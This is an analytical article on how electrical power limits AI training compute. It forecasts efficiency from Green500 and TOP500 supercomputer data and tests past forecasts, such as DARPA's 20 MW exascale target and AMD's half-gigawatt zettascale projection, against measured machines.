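# Power-limited scaling of AI training clusters, forecast from supercomputer energy efficiency trends

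## How electrical power sets the size of a training run

Developers train large AI models on clusters of thousands of specialized chips that run for weeks or months. Each cluster has a maximum electrical supply, called its power budget. When that budget is fixed, operators can speed up the cluster only by doing more arithmetic per unit of energy, and the growth in computation this allows is called power-limited scaling. The Green500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, has tracked this efficiency since 2007, and forecasters extrapolate its trend to estimate how much computation a given power supply will allow for AI training.

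AI models have improved fairly predictably as developers used more computation to train them, so forecasts of AI progress often depend on forecasts of computation. If electricity becomes the scarce input, the growth of training computation depends largely on how fast new power becomes available and how fast energy efficiency improves.

### Units

A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is a rate of one joule per second. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Power budgets are in watts because they describe how fast a cluster uses energy. The total energy a cluster uses in a training run is its power multiplied by the length of the run.

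Computation has the same pair of quantities, a speed and a total. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, usually an addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. Speed is measured in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train one model. Many writers use "FLOPS" for both the speed and the total. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) with the research institute Epoch AI, avoids "FLOPS" because of this ambiguity.

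Energy efficiency links the two pairs. It is speed divided by power, measured in FLOP/s per watt. Because a watt is a joule per second, the seconds cancel, and FLOP/s per watt equals FLOP per joule.

The same chip has a higher peak speed in FLOP/s when it uses fewer bits to represent each number, so a speed means little unless the number format is stated. Scientific computing traditionally uses 64 bits. AI training has mostly used 16, with some developers moving to 8.

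### The identity

Every forecast of power-limited training rests on one multiplication:

training compute = facility power × peak FLOP/s per watt of facility power × utilization × duration

Facility power is the maximum power a site can draw, including power for servers, networking and cooling. It is the right measure here because it determines how many chips the operator can install. Multiplying it by time somewhat overstates electricity use, because AI servers consume on average about 70% of their rated power, according to an estimate cited by EPRI.

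Most mistakes occur in peak FLOP/s per watt, because its value depends on which equipment's power the analyst counts. The H100, the Nvidia chip behind many of the largest training runs of 2024 and 2025, has a thermal design power of 700 W. This is the heat its cooling system must be able to remove, and a fair proxy for its sustained power consumption. A common server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kW, or 1,275 W per chip, because its processors, fans and network cards also need power. For a large cluster, EPRI estimates about 1,500 W per chip. The H100's peak speed is about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so its peak efficiency is about 1.4, 0.8 or 0.7 trillion FLOP/s per watt, depending on whether the analyst uses the power of the chip, the server or the cluster.

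| Where the power is counted | Watts per H100 | Peak 16-bit FLOP per joule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chip alone | 700 | 1.4 × 10^12 |
| The chip's share of its server | 1,275 | 7.8 × 10^11 |
| The chip's share of a large cluster | about 1,500 | 6.7 × 10^11 |

Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is a data center's total power divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and other building loads add 20% to the power the computers use. Modern AI data centers have a PUE of 1.1 to 1.3. Across the industry, PUE fell from 2.2 in 2010 to 1.55 in 2022. Because it cannot go below 1, most of the gain from better buildings has already been made. EPRI calculates that Google, with a PUE of 1.1, could cut its power by only about 9% more by reaching that limit.

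PUE should be applied only once. Multiplying the server's 1,275 W per GPU by a PUE of 1.2 gives 1,530 W, close to the cluster figure of 1,500 W. EPRI compares the 1,500 W with xAI's data center in Memphis, which draws 150 MW for 100,000 H100s, so it is reasonable to read that figure as already including cooling. Multiplying it by 1.2 would count the cooling twice and lower the estimated number of GPUs that a given power supply can support by a sixth.

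Utilization is the share of theoretical peak performance that a training run achieves. Large runs typically reach 30–40%, because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory or other chips. EPRI found no clear trend in utilization over time. Better software could raise it, but larger clusters make communication between chips harder. Since utilization cannot exceed 100%, it can increase by a factor of about 2.5 at most.

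Duration is the length of the run in seconds. Many recent large runs lasted close to 100 days. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days, and Meta trained its Llama 405B model for 90 days. The longest disclosed run among recent large models was Falcon-180B's, which took 180 days.

### One gigawatt of H100s

Suppose that an operator has one gigawatt and fills the site with H100s.

- One billion watts at 1,500 W per chip runs about 670,000 chips.
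- At 10^15 FLOP/s each, their combined peak speed is about 6.7 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic.
- At 35% utilization the cluster achieves about 2.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s.
- One hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run performs about 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

Utilization of 30% would give 1.7 × 10^27 and 40% would give 2.3 × 10^27, so this uncertainty changes the total by about 15% either way. The choice of chip has a larger effect. EPRI estimates that Nvidia's next-generation B200 is about 62% more efficient than the H100, which would raise the total to roughly 3.3 × 10^27 if the overheads grew in proportion to the chip's power. A site opening in 2026 would normally do better than the H100 baseline.

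xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, offers a check. The company used about 100,000 H100s at a site with a peak capacity of 150 MW, perhaps for 120 days. At full speed those chips would have performed about 1.04 × 10^27 FLOP in that time. EPRI puts the actual training compute at roughly 4 × 10^26, which implies a utilization of 39%, at the top of the usual range. I would not lean on this agreement too hard, because analysts often estimate a model's compute from chip counts and run lengths in the first place.

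### Growth factors and doubling times

Forecasts rarely need the absolute numbers. They follow how each factor grows, and since the identity is a product, the growth factors multiply as well. EPRI rearranges it to find the growth of power:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in duration × growth in energy efficiency)

If training compute grows 4x a year, runs lengthen by 26% a year and hardware becomes 40% more efficient each year, power must grow by 4 ÷ 1.26 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.27x a year. If power and utilization stay constant, the growth factor for compute is the product of the growth factors for efficiency and duration.

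Sources on efficiency often give a doubling time instead of a yearly growth factor. To convert, raise 2 to the power of one over the doubling time in years:

growth factor = 2^(1 ÷ doubling time)

A doubling time of 2.1 years means growth of 2^(1/2.1), or about 1.39x a year. A doubling time of 2.6 years, the pace since 2000 under Koomey's law (the observation that computations per joule double at a regular interval), means about 1.31x a year. Dividing 100% by the doubling time overstates annual growth because it ignores compounding. For 2.1 years, it gives 48% instead of 39%. The doubling time in years is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of the annual growth factor, so growth of 1.26x a year means doubling every three years.

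Small differences in these rates become large over a decade. Efficiency rises about 27-fold in ten years if it doubles every 2.1 years, but about 14-fold if it doubles every 2.6 years. An error of six months in the doubling time therefore puts a ten-year forecast off by nearly a factor of two.

### How the TOP500 and Green500 measure speed and power

The longest public record of whole-machine efficiency comes from supercomputing. The TOP500 has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993, and the Green500 ranks machines from that list by efficiency. Both use LINPACK, a benchmark in which the computer solves a very large system of linear equations. The operation count for n equations is fixed at about two-thirds of n cubed, according to TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark*, and speed is that count divided by the time taken. Operators may choose the problem size and tune the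 software to get the best result, known as Rmax.

TOP500's rules require full 64-bit arithmetic. They bar programs that compute a rough answer in a shorter format and then refine it, as well as shortcuts that reduce the number of multiplications. TOP500 lists Rmax, the measured speed, alongside Rpeak, the theoretical peak, which its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes as a paper calculation of the operations a machine could complete in a given time. LINPACK is a regular problem that suits parallel machines, so Rmax is often fairly close to Rpeak. China's LineShine, which entered at the top of the list in June 2026, reached 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s according to TOP500 (2026), about 80% of its theoretical peak. AI training runs reach at most half that percentage of peak.

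For the Green500, operators divide LINPACK speed by the average power that the machine draws during the calculation. They follow the EE HPC Working Group's *Energy Efficient High Performance Computing Power Measurement Methodology*, which the group wrote with the Green500 and TOP500 and which defines three levels of measurement quality. At Level 3, the operator meters the entire machine with instruments accurate to 1%. At Level 2, the operator normally needs to meter only an eighth of the computing nodes, with instruments accurate to 2%, and scales the reading up. At Level 1, the instruments need only be accurate to 5%, and the sample can be as little as 40 kilowatts of hardware, which is 0.2% of a 20-megawatt machine.

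All three levels cover the core phase of the run, when the machine solves the equations. Power draw falls as the remaining problem shrinks. On Muir, a machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, it dropped by about 8% during the calculation. Averaging over the full phase stops operators from measuring only the minutes when the draw is lowest.

The measurement level can change a machine's score. The EE HPC Working Group's slides *New Considerations for the Level 1 Measurement Methodology* (2014) report results for the German supercomputer SuperMUC under an earlier version of the rules. It scored 1,055 million FLOP/s per watt at Level 1, with only the computing nodes counted, and 994 million at Level 2, with a larger sample and the network included. A 6% gap can change the order of machines with similar scores on the list, but it is small compared with efficiency gains of 30–40% a year.

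Machine size also affects the ranking. KAIROS, a small system in Toulouse, took first place in November 2025 with 73.28 billion FLOP/s per watt, and TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. The larger ROMEO-2025, which has the same architecture, scored 70.9 billion. TOP500 (2025) attributes the difference to size, since efficiency tends to fall slightly as systems grow. The pattern is not perfectly regular, since a third machine of the same design scored 69.4 billion despite being smaller than ROMEO-2025. Still, the top Green500 scores somewhat overstate the efficiency a very large cluster would achieve. The published figures also need careful reading, because dividing KAIROS's listed speed by its listed power of 46 kilowatts gives about 66 billion FLOP/s per watt, a tenth below its official score. A separate run tuned for efficiency would explain the gap.

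A Green500 score cannot be used directly in the identity. It covers the nodes, the network and cooling devices inside the machine but need not include the building's cooling plant, so the analyst still has to divide by PUE. The score already accounts for utilization, because LINPACK measures achieved speed. LINPACK uses 64-bit arithmetic, however. KAIROS uses Nvidia chips of the same generation as the H100, yet its 73 billion FLOP per joule is about a ninth of the 16-bit peak figure for an H100 cluster, and number format accounts for much of that difference. Forecasters therefore use the Green500's growth rate but take the starting level from AI hardware.

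### Solving for power or for compute

Forecasters can use the identity in two directions. One is to start with the amount of training compute that developers are likely to want and solve for power. With the same utilization and duration as before, a run of 10^28 FLOP on H100s would need about 5 GW, and one on chips twice as efficient would need 2.5 GW. EPRI takes this approach, projecting the growth of training compute and dividing out efficiency and duration to estimate the power that the largest runs will need.

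The other method is to start with the power that a site or region can plausibly supply and calculate how much compute it can support. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* uses this method and applies similar reasoning to the supply of chips and data.

More efficient chips reduce the power needed for a fixed amount of compute, or allow a larger training run on a fixed amount of power. EPRI acknowledges that the factors are not independent, and that a breakthrough in efficiency could lead developers to train bigger models on the same electricity, especially where power is already the constraint. Similarly, if training durations grow more slowly, companies might build larger clusters or accept slower growth in compute. The identity holds in either case, so it can't be used to predict which they will choose.

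## The 20-megawatt exascale target and how the forecasts turned out

The first large test of power-limited forecasting was in scientific computing. In 2007 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) asked a group of engineers what it would take to build an exascale computer, one that performs 10^18 FLOP/s (one exaflop/s), by 2015. DARPA wanted the machine to run on 20 MW. It therefore had to reach 50 billion FLOP/s per watt in 64-bit arithmetic, or 20 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. At one exaflop/s, each picojoule per operation adds one megawatt to the machine's power.

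### Why 20 megawatts

Peter Kogge, who led DARPA's group, begins *The Tops in Flops* (2011) with Blue Waters, a supercomputer then under construction in Illinois that would draw 15 MW to deliver 10^16 FLOP/s. Reaching exascale would take a hundred of them and 1.5 GW, which Kogge called absurd. An advisory subcommittee of the U.S. Department of Energy also estimated that scaling up existing systems to exascale would take more than a gigawatt. DARPA set limits of 20 MW and 500 racks, and meeting the power limit required about 75 times the efficiency of Blue Waters.

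The U.S. Department of Energy, which would buy and run the machines, also had an economic reason for the 20 MW target. Its *Architectures and Technology for Extreme Scale Computing*, the report of a December 2009 workshop, assumes a purchase price of $200 million and aims to keep running costs below that. At about $1 million per megawatt-year, electricity for a 20 MW machine would take ten years to cost as much as the machine itself, while electricity for a 100 MW machine would take two. The participants also considered how much power designers could reasonably pack into a given space. They described the limit as "movable, but at great cost and design risk".

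JASON's *Technical Challenges of Exascale Computing* (2013), from a group of scientists that advises the US government, adds that 20 MW was a typical load for a large data center at the time. So the cap came from budgets and buildings, and the department could relax it. In a later briefing for vendors, it allowed 20 to 30 MW, according to CIO's *U.S. wants 50x gain in solving science problems*. Data Center Dynamics reports a range of 20 to 60 MW for successors to the first exascale system.

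### What engineers expected

Early estimates of exascale power varied widely. Horst Simon of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory collected several while DARPA's study was under way. A Berkeley study of climate modeling estimated 20 MW by extrapolating from IBM's Blue Gene, which used many slow, low-power processors, and 179 MW by extrapolating from AMD's server chips. This ninefold difference came entirely from the choice of product line. A Department of Energy report estimated 130 MW.

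Kogge's group worked from components instead. The circuits then used about 70 picojoules per operation, and the group expected engineers to cut this to 5 to 10 picojoules within a decade. Arithmetic alone would then fit easily within the budget, but each operation takes two 64-bit numbers and produces a third, and moving those bits between chips, boards and racks uses far more energy than the calculation. Including that movement, Kogge expected a conventional design in 2015 to need 1,000 to 10,000 picojoules per operation, or 1 to 10 GW for an exascale machine.

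The group therefore designed a new machine from scratch. Bill Dally, later Nvidia's chief scientist, sketched a processor with 742 cores running at half a volt and 16 memory chips attached directly. Each processor would perform almost 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and an exascale machine would fill 583 racks and draw 67 MW. Even that estimate depended on programs rarely needing data from distant memory. A later study with less favorable assumptions put the power closer to 500 MW.

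DARPA published the group's report in September 2008. According to Scientific Computing's *Power a Major Hurdle on Road to Exascale*, the report called current technology trends "insufficient" to reach exascale in five to ten years. Kogge went further in 2011, writing that a practical exascale machine might not be possible in the foreseeable future.

JASON was more optimistic in April 2013. It thought a machine with a theoretical peak of one exaflop/s within 20 MW was likely in six to ten years, or between 2019 and 2023. But it concluded that an affordable exascale machine would have too little memory, and too slow a connection to it, for many of the department's programs. Delivering one 64-bit number from memory for every operation would have taken 1.3 GW with the parts available then, and still about 320 MW with those JASON expected in 2020.

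### Koomey's law and its slowdown

In 2011 Jonathan Koomey and colleagues published a survey of computers going back to the 1950s. They found that the number of computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled about every 1.57 years, the original rate in Koomey's law. The fitted line accounted for more than 98% of the variation in the data (R² above 0.98). That is growth of 1.56x a year, or about 83-fold in a decade. The rate describes computers running at full load, so it applies better to supercomputers and training clusters than to office machines that sit idle most of the day.

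Much of the gain came from Dennard scaling, which shrinks a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor. Halving both cut the energy per switch to an eighth, because energy is proportional to the capacitance, which halved, and to the square of the voltage, which fell to a quarter. JASON traces processor voltages from about 5 volts in 1995 to about 1 volt ten years later. That drop alone would cut the energy per switch 25-fold.

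Voltages then stopped falling, because very small transistors leak current even when off, and a lower voltage makes it harder to switch them reliably. At constant voltage, halving a transistor's dimensions saves only half the energy per switch instead of seven-eighths. In 2016, Koomey and Samuel Naffziger of AMD re-examined the record and found that efficiency had doubled only about every 2.6 years since 2000.

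### The 2013 readings of the Green500

In *Trends in Energy-Efficient Computing*, Subramaniam, Saunders and colleagues measured the trend in supercomputer efficiency directly, using eight Green500 lists from June 2009 to November 2012. On each list they averaged the scores of the 5, 10, 50 and 100 most efficient machines, so that one small, highly efficient system could not dominate the result. They fitted a straight line to each series of averages. For the top five, the line rose by 287 million FLOP/s per watt with each six-month list (R² = 0.96). For the top 100, it rose about half as fast.

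The top-five trend line, extended forward, gives 5.78 billion FLOP/s per watt for 2018 and 6.93 billion for 2020. DARPA's target required 50 billion, 7.2 times the 2020 figure. An exascale machine with the projected 2020 efficiency would have drawn 144 MW.

This forecast is weak because it extrapolates a straight line. The line adds the same amount every year, so its percentage growth falls from about 25% a year at the end of 2012 to 8% in 2020. A line can fit three and a half years of exponential growth quite well and still be badly wrong over the next eight. Subramaniam and colleagues acknowledged that not all their data were linear but considered the approximation good.

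They also wrote that the target seemed unachievable given Koomey's 1.57-year doubling, but at that rate their own numbers put it within reach by early 2020. Titan, the fastest supercomputer of November 2012, delivered 2.14 billion FLOP/s per watt. Reaching 50 billion required a 23-fold improvement, or about four and a half doublings, which would take seven years at Koomey's original rate.

An undated analysis on RPubs, a site where statisticians post their work, also forecast a 20 MW exascale machine for early 2020. It extrapolated "exascalar", a measure that Subramaniam and colleagues also used, which combines a machine's shortfalls in speed and efficiency on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation was a straight line, which on that scale assumes constant percentage growth.

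Wu-chun Feng, founder of the Green500 and a co-author of the 2013 study, gave a much higher power figure that summer. In AIwire's *Green500 Founder on Getting to Exascale*, an interview about the June 2013 list, he estimated that an exascale machine would take 300 to 400 MW "right now". At 10^18 FLOP/s, that is 2.5 to 3.3 billion FLOP/s per watt, roughly the efficiency of the best machines on the list. Feng called this an extrapolation, but he was extrapolating to a larger machine, not a later year. He considered it a best case because the leading machines were small.

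### Koomey's fit for 2009–2019

Six years later there was enough data for a better fit. Koomey's *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time* summarizes a 2019 paper he wrote with Zachary Schmidt and Naffziger. They used the TOP500's power data from 2009 onward, judging that it became reliable that year. Because machines stay on the list for years, the researchers counted each one only once, in the year it started operating. This kept old hardware from lowering the efficiency figures for later years.

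Efficiency doubled every 2.1 years between 2009 and 2019. The rate was the same for the fastest machine, the top 10% and the whole set, although individual machines in the larger groups scattered much more widely around the trend line. The speed of the fastest machines doubled about every year from 2002 to 2009, then every 2.3 years from 2009 to 2019, slightly more slowly than efficiency did.

They then compared their trend with Frontier, an exascale machine that Oak Ridge National Laboratory planned to open in 2021. Its planned efficiency was above the trend line. AMD, Naffziger's employer, was supplying Frontier's processors and so had an interest in that comparison, though the historical fit rests on public data. The IEEE Computer Society, however, used data from the end of 2019 to estimate that existing designs could deliver about 0.2 exaflop/s within 20 MW, and it called the necessary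 fivefold improvement unrealistic.

### The forecasts against Frontier

Frontier entered the TOP500 in June 2022 with a LINPACK speed of 1.102 exaflop/s and an efficiency of 52.23 billion FLOP/s per watt, according to TOP500 (2022). These figures imply a total power draw of 21.1 MW, or 19.1 MW per exaflop/s. Frontier slightly exceeded the efficiency target, seven years after DARPA's date.

For a fair comparison, every forecast except the straight line starts from Eurora, the small Italian machine that led the Green500 in June 2013. The straight line starts from the top-five average. Eurora scored 3.2 billion FLOP/s per watt, so an exaflop/s at its efficiency would need 313 MW, which is within Feng's range. Frontier first appeared on the list nine years later. With a doubling time of 2.1 years, efficiency grows over that period by a factor of 2^(9 ÷ 2.1), or 19.5, which brings 313 MW down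 to 16 MW. The table gives the other cases.

| Assumption | Billion FLOP/s per watt, June 2022 | MW per exaflop/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No improvement after June 2013 | 3.2 | 313 |
| Straight line of Subramaniam and colleagues | 7.8 | 128 |
| Doubling every 2.6 years | 35 | 28 |
| Doubling every 2.1 years | 62 | 16 |
| Doubling every 1.57 years | 170 | 6 |
| Frontier, measured | 52.2 | 19 |

From Eurora to Frontier, efficiency doubled every 2.2 years. The forecast using a 2.1-year doubling time was closest, at 19% too high, while the one using 2.6 years was about a third too low. Koomey's original rate overestimated efficiency more than threefold, and the straight-line forecast underestimated it almost sevenfold.

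Part of the remaining error comes from comparing a small machine with a huge one. Oak Ridge also ran a single-rack test version of Frontier, which TOP500 (2022) lists at 62.8 billion FLOP/s per watt, almost exactly the 2.1-year projection from Eurora. The same doubling time also fits two large machines. Starting from Titan's score in November 2012, it projects 49 billion for June 2022, within 6% of Frontier. Two matches this close are partly luck, but they suggest that most of the 19% error came from the difference in size.

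The success of the 2.1-year rate is less impressive as a forecast because Koomey and his co-authors fitted it to data from 2009–2019, which covers about six of the nine years in the test. The remaining three account for a gain of only 2.7-fold. In 2013 a forecaster would have had Koomey's original rate and the straight line, which give 6 and 128 MW, a more than twentyfold difference. The 2.6-year rate, available in 2016, is probably the fairest test of what the method could predict. It gave 28 MW, about 50% too high, with six years still to go.

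The benchmark also overstates Frontier's practical efficiency in two ways. First, Frontier drew 21.1 MW during the test but draws 29 MW at peak use, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD-Powered Frontier Supercomputer Breaks the Exascale Barrier, Now Fastest in the World*. A site has to supply the larger amount, which is 26 MW per exaflop/s of LINPACK speed. Second, LINPACK reuses data already close to the processor, while Kogge's worst estimates concerned programs that keep fetching data from far away. He noted that realistic applications of his day used only 5 to 10% of a machine's peak speed. Frontier reached 69% of its 1.6 exaflop/s peak on LINPACK, by TOP500's figures, so its score does not refute his warning about other programs.

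The component studies were more accurate than their reputation might suggest. On the 2.1-year trend, an exascale machine would still have needed about 160 MW in mid-2015 and 60 MW in mid-2018. The DARPA group was right that the technology would not be ready within five to ten years. Kogge's later doubts that it would be ready in the foreseeable future were too pessimistic, and JASON's range of 2019 to 2023 was correct.

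### What delivered the gain

Frontier pairs ordinary AMD processors with AMD's MI250X accelerators, which perform thousands of simple operations in parallel and use less energy on instruction control. In *The Supercomputing Efficiency Curve Bends In The Right Direction*, an interview with Koomey and Naffziger about their 2019 paper, Prickett Morgan guessed that an exascale machine without accelerators would need about 80 MW, roughly four times what Frontier needed per exaflop/s.

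But the leading machines of 2013 already had accelerators, so the switch to them cannot explain most of the improvement after that year. The accelerators themselves also became much more efficient. Titan used Nvidia's K20, which achieved 4.98 billion FLOP/s per watt for the chip alone, according to the figures Feng gave AIwire. Frontier achieved more than ten times that for the entire machine, including its network.

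Smaller transistors were one reason. The K20 used a 28-nanometer process and the MI250X a 6-nanometer one. These names no longer describe a physical length, but each new process still reduces the energy per switch. Participants in the 2009 workshop had expected the energy of a 64-bit multiply-and-add to fall from 100 picojoules to about 11 by 2018, but the energy of reading its inputs from memory to fall only from 2,000 picojoules to 1,000. With better transistors alone, a machine would therefore still have spent nearly all its energy moving data.

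Packaging reduced the energy used to move data. According to the U.S. Department of Energy workshop report, the energy needed to send data along a copper wire rises with the square of the wire's length, so halving the distance cuts the energy to a quarter. The MI250X has two processor dies and their stacks of memory in a single package, whereas older designs placed memory in separate modules across a circuit board. Dally's design for DARPA had also brought memory and processor together.

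The gain is hard to divide neatly between these causes, because designers use the extra transistors from a new process to build more specialized circuits, which need faster memory to keep them supplied with data. When the industry was aiming for exascale by 2020, Villa, Johnson and colleagues at Nvidia expected architecture, circuit design and manufacturing together to deliver the necessary 20-fold improvement.

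A trend line could not have identified any of these changes in advance, but it did not need to, because the fitted rate already averages over many earlier improvements of the same sort. Extrapolating that rate does assume that someone will keep funding such improvements. CIO reported that the US government was spending nearly $300 million in a single year on exascale development. Vendors also knew the power limit they had to meet, so the target itself probably helped improve efficiency, an effect that an extrapolation from past machines does not include.

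Efficiency also improves in uneven steps around the trend line. On the November 2022 Green500, the machines in second to seventh place all had similar AMD-based designs (HPCwire, 2022), so one generation of products had changed most of the top of the list at once. A forecast with the right doubling time can still be far off for a particular year if a new generation arrives early or late. Frontier opened a year later than planned, and the trend line, at 1.39x a year, rose by 39% over that year.

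## AMD's forecast of a half-gigawatt zettascale machine

In February 2023, AMD, which made Frontier's processors, extended the efficiency trend to a machine a thousand times as fast as Frontier. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, told the International Solid-State Circuits Conference that supercomputer efficiency was doubling every 2.2 years. If that continued, a zettascale machine (10^21 FLOP/s) would arrive around 2035 and draw 500 MW. According to The Next Platform, Su called that much power "not practical" because it was on the order of a nuclear power plant's output.

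### How AMD drew the line

AMD's *Advancing Efficiency*, a slide deck from a November 2023 conference, plots the forecast on Green500 data, so it describes whole machines running LINPACK in 64-bit arithmetic. The chart has three labeled efficiencies. The lowest, 3.2 billion FLOP/s per watt, matches Eurora's score in June 2013. The exascale point is at 52 billion FLOP/s per watt and 21 MW, which are Frontier's figures. The zettascale point is at 2,140 billion FLOP/s per watt and 500 MW, although dividing 10^21 FLOP/s by that efficiency gives 467 MW.

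The deck does not explain the 2,140, but Su also gave a doubling time of 1.2 years for supercomputer speed in her talk, which reproduces the figure.

- Frontier started at 1.102 exaflop/s, so a zettaflop/s requires a 907-fold increase, or 9.8 doublings.
- At 1.2 years each, those doublings take 11.8 years and end in spring 2034.
- Over 11.8 years, efficiency doubles 5.4 times. That is a 41-fold gain, from 52 billion to about 2,140 billion FLOP/s per watt.

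The half-gigawatt forecast depends on the speed trend as much as on the efficiency trend. Speed grows 1.78x a year and efficiency 1.37x, so power has to grow 1.30x a year. If speed instead doubled every 2.3 years, as Koomey et al. found for the fastest machines, a zettaflop/s machine would arrive around 2045 and, on AMD's efficiency trend, would need only about 15 MW.

Supercomputer speed has fallen far behind AMD's assumption, which implies a 14 exaflop/s machine by November 2026. The fastest machine on that month's list, LineShine, reached 2.2 exaflop/s. In October 2021, Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, had set an even bolder target for Intel of zettascale in 2027.

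Su considered half a gigawatt impractical for a supercomputer, and no machine in the top ten comes close to using that much, but AI companies have already passed it. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* cites Epoch AI's estimate that the two largest AI data centers, Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene, have the combined computing power of 2.1 million H100s. Even if their chips were twice as efficient as the H100, the two sites together would need about 1.6 GW.

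Some AI clusters are also called zettascale, in a different sense. Tom's Hardware's *AMD says zettascale supercomputers will need half a gigawatt to operate* mentions an Oracle cluster of 131,072 Nvidia Blackwell chips rated at 2.4 zettaflop/s. That is 18 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, about 18 times the H100's 16-bit peak, so the rating must be a theoretical peak in a much shorter number format, probably 4 bits. AMD's *From CES 2026 to Yottaflops* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2022 at about one zettaflop/s. Neither figure is relevant to a forecast of measured 64-bit speed.

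### The line against the lists

AMD's line passes through Frontier, so we can test it by extending it from Frontier's 52.2 billion FLOP/s per watt in June 2022. The line reaches 153 billion in November 2025 and 210 billion in November 2026. The table compares it with the most efficient machine on each list, in billions of FLOP/s per watt.

| List | Green500 leader | Leader's score | AMD's line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
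| June 2022 | Frontier's test system | 62.7 | 52 |
| November 2024 | JEDI | 72.7 | 112 |
| June 2025 | JEDI | 72.7 | 134 |
| November 2025 | KAIROS | 73.3 | 153 |
| June 2026 | KAIROS | 73.3 | 184 |
| November 2026 | KAIROS | 73.3 | 210 |

The table reuses KAIROS's June score for November 2026. ITPro again names KAIROS as the leader, and Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* reports that the ten most efficient machines kept their positions.

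A more lenient test extends the line backward from 2,140 billion in 2035. Depending on whether the machine arrives in January or July, the line gives 102 to 119 billion for November 2025 and 140 to 163 billion for November 2026. KAIROS still falls well short. This line also fits the past badly, giving only 35 to 41 billion for June 2022, when Frontier had already reached 52 billion.

From June 2022 to November 2026, the leading score rose 17% in total, or 1.036x a year. At that pace, efficiency doubles every 20 years. Over the previous nine years, from Eurora to Frontier's test system, it grew 1.39x a year. Treating June 2013 to November 2026 as one trend gives a doubling time of about three years, but obscures how abruptly growth slowed.

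The slowdown extends beyond the top-ranked machine. By TOP500's figures, the ten best scores averaged 67.6 billion FLOP/s per watt in November 2024 and 68.6 billion in June 2026, a gain of 1.5%. JEDI, a development system for the German supercomputer JUPITER, has the same architecture as KAIROS, so the same design led the list in November 2026 as two years earlier. Both machines use Nvidia's GH200, which combines a CPU with a GPU of the H100's generation.

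AMD had some warning of this. A month after Su's talk, AMD engineer Manne (2023) showed the same forecast in her own talk, *Save Us From Ourselves!*, alongside a chart of GPU efficiency in 32-bit arithmetic with a note that growth was slowing. Her charts of the Green500's top ten show a 12-fold gain from June 2013 to June 2021 and a 20-fold gain to June 2022. That implies an increase of two-thirds in the final year, so AMD started its forecast line just after an unusually large jump. Starting from the 2021 level instead would lower the line by less than a fifth, far too little to close a nearly threefold gap.

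Tom's Hardware reports that AMD showed the line again at a supercomputing conference in June 2025, even though the Green500 leader was by then at little more than half the efficiency the line implied.

One cause of the slowdown is chipmakers' focus on shorter number formats. Hsiao, in *Nvidia's Green500 lead wavers as Chinese supercomputer lags*, cites The Register's finding that Nvidia's 1,200 W Blackwell chip is slower than the 700 W H100 in 64-bit matrix arithmetic.

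Another reason is that little new hardware reaches the list. Only 27 machines in the November 2026 edition were new, the fewest ever according to TOP500, and ITPro blames AI companies for buying up memory and other components. I doubt that shortages explain most of the slowdown, since the leading score had barely moved in the year before November 2025. HPC7, a large machine that the Italian energy company Eni added in June 2026, still uses AMD's MI300A, a version of the MI300 chip that Su described in her 2023 talk. Since that talk, buyers who want efficient 64-bit arithmetic have had few better chips to choose from.

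### Record holders and full-size machines

KAIROS reaches about 1/330 of an exaflop/s, so its score is a poor guide to what a large machine can do. The table compares the five exascale machines and HPC7, using speed and power from the June 2026 TOP500 list. The last column gives the power needed for one zettaflop/s at each machine's efficiency.

| Machine | Exaflop/s | MW | Billion FLOP/s per watt | GW per zettaflop/s |
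| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LineShine | 2.198 | 42.2 | 52.1 | 19.2 |
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 29.7 | 60.9 | 16.4 |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 24.6 | 55.0 | 18.2 |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 38.7 | 26.2 | 38.2 |
| JUPITER | 1.000 | 15.8 | 63.3 | 15.8 |
| HPC7 | 0.572 | 8.7 | 65.4 | 15.3 |

JUPITER, the most efficient of the exascale machines, has an efficiency score 21% above Frontier's original one. Averaged over the period to November 2026, that is growth of 1.045x a year, slightly faster than the growth of the record holders but far slower than AMD's 1.37x. If that rate continued, a zettaflop/s machine at the start of 2035 would draw about 11 GW. If efficiency instead immediately returned to doubling every 2.2 years, starting from JUPITER's level, it would reach AMD's 2,140 billion flop/s per watt around the beginning of 2038.

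KAIROS and JUPITER use the same chips and server design, yet JUPITER's reported efficiency is 14% lower. TOP500 (2026) attributes such gaps to size, but the way operators measure power may matter more. Dividing KAIROS's listed speed by its listed power gives 66 billion FLOP/s per watt, only 5% above JUPITER. The same calculation gives between 61 and 62 billion for ROMEO-2025 and the Levante extension, the small machines in second and third place, both below JUPITER. An efficiency in the low 60s of billions of FLOP/s per watt is therefore the safer starting point for forecasting a large cluster.

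LineShine is the clearest example of growth without efficiency gains. It is twice as fast as Frontier was in June 2022 and draws twice the power, so the two top-ranked machines are equally efficient despite being four years apart. But LineShine is unusual because it has no accelerators and relies entirely on Chinese-designed processors. Hsiao notes that export restrictions keep Nvidia's most advanced chips out of Chinese supercomputers. El Capitan and JUPITER are better evidence of what the available technology allows.

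### AMD's roadmap and efficiency goals

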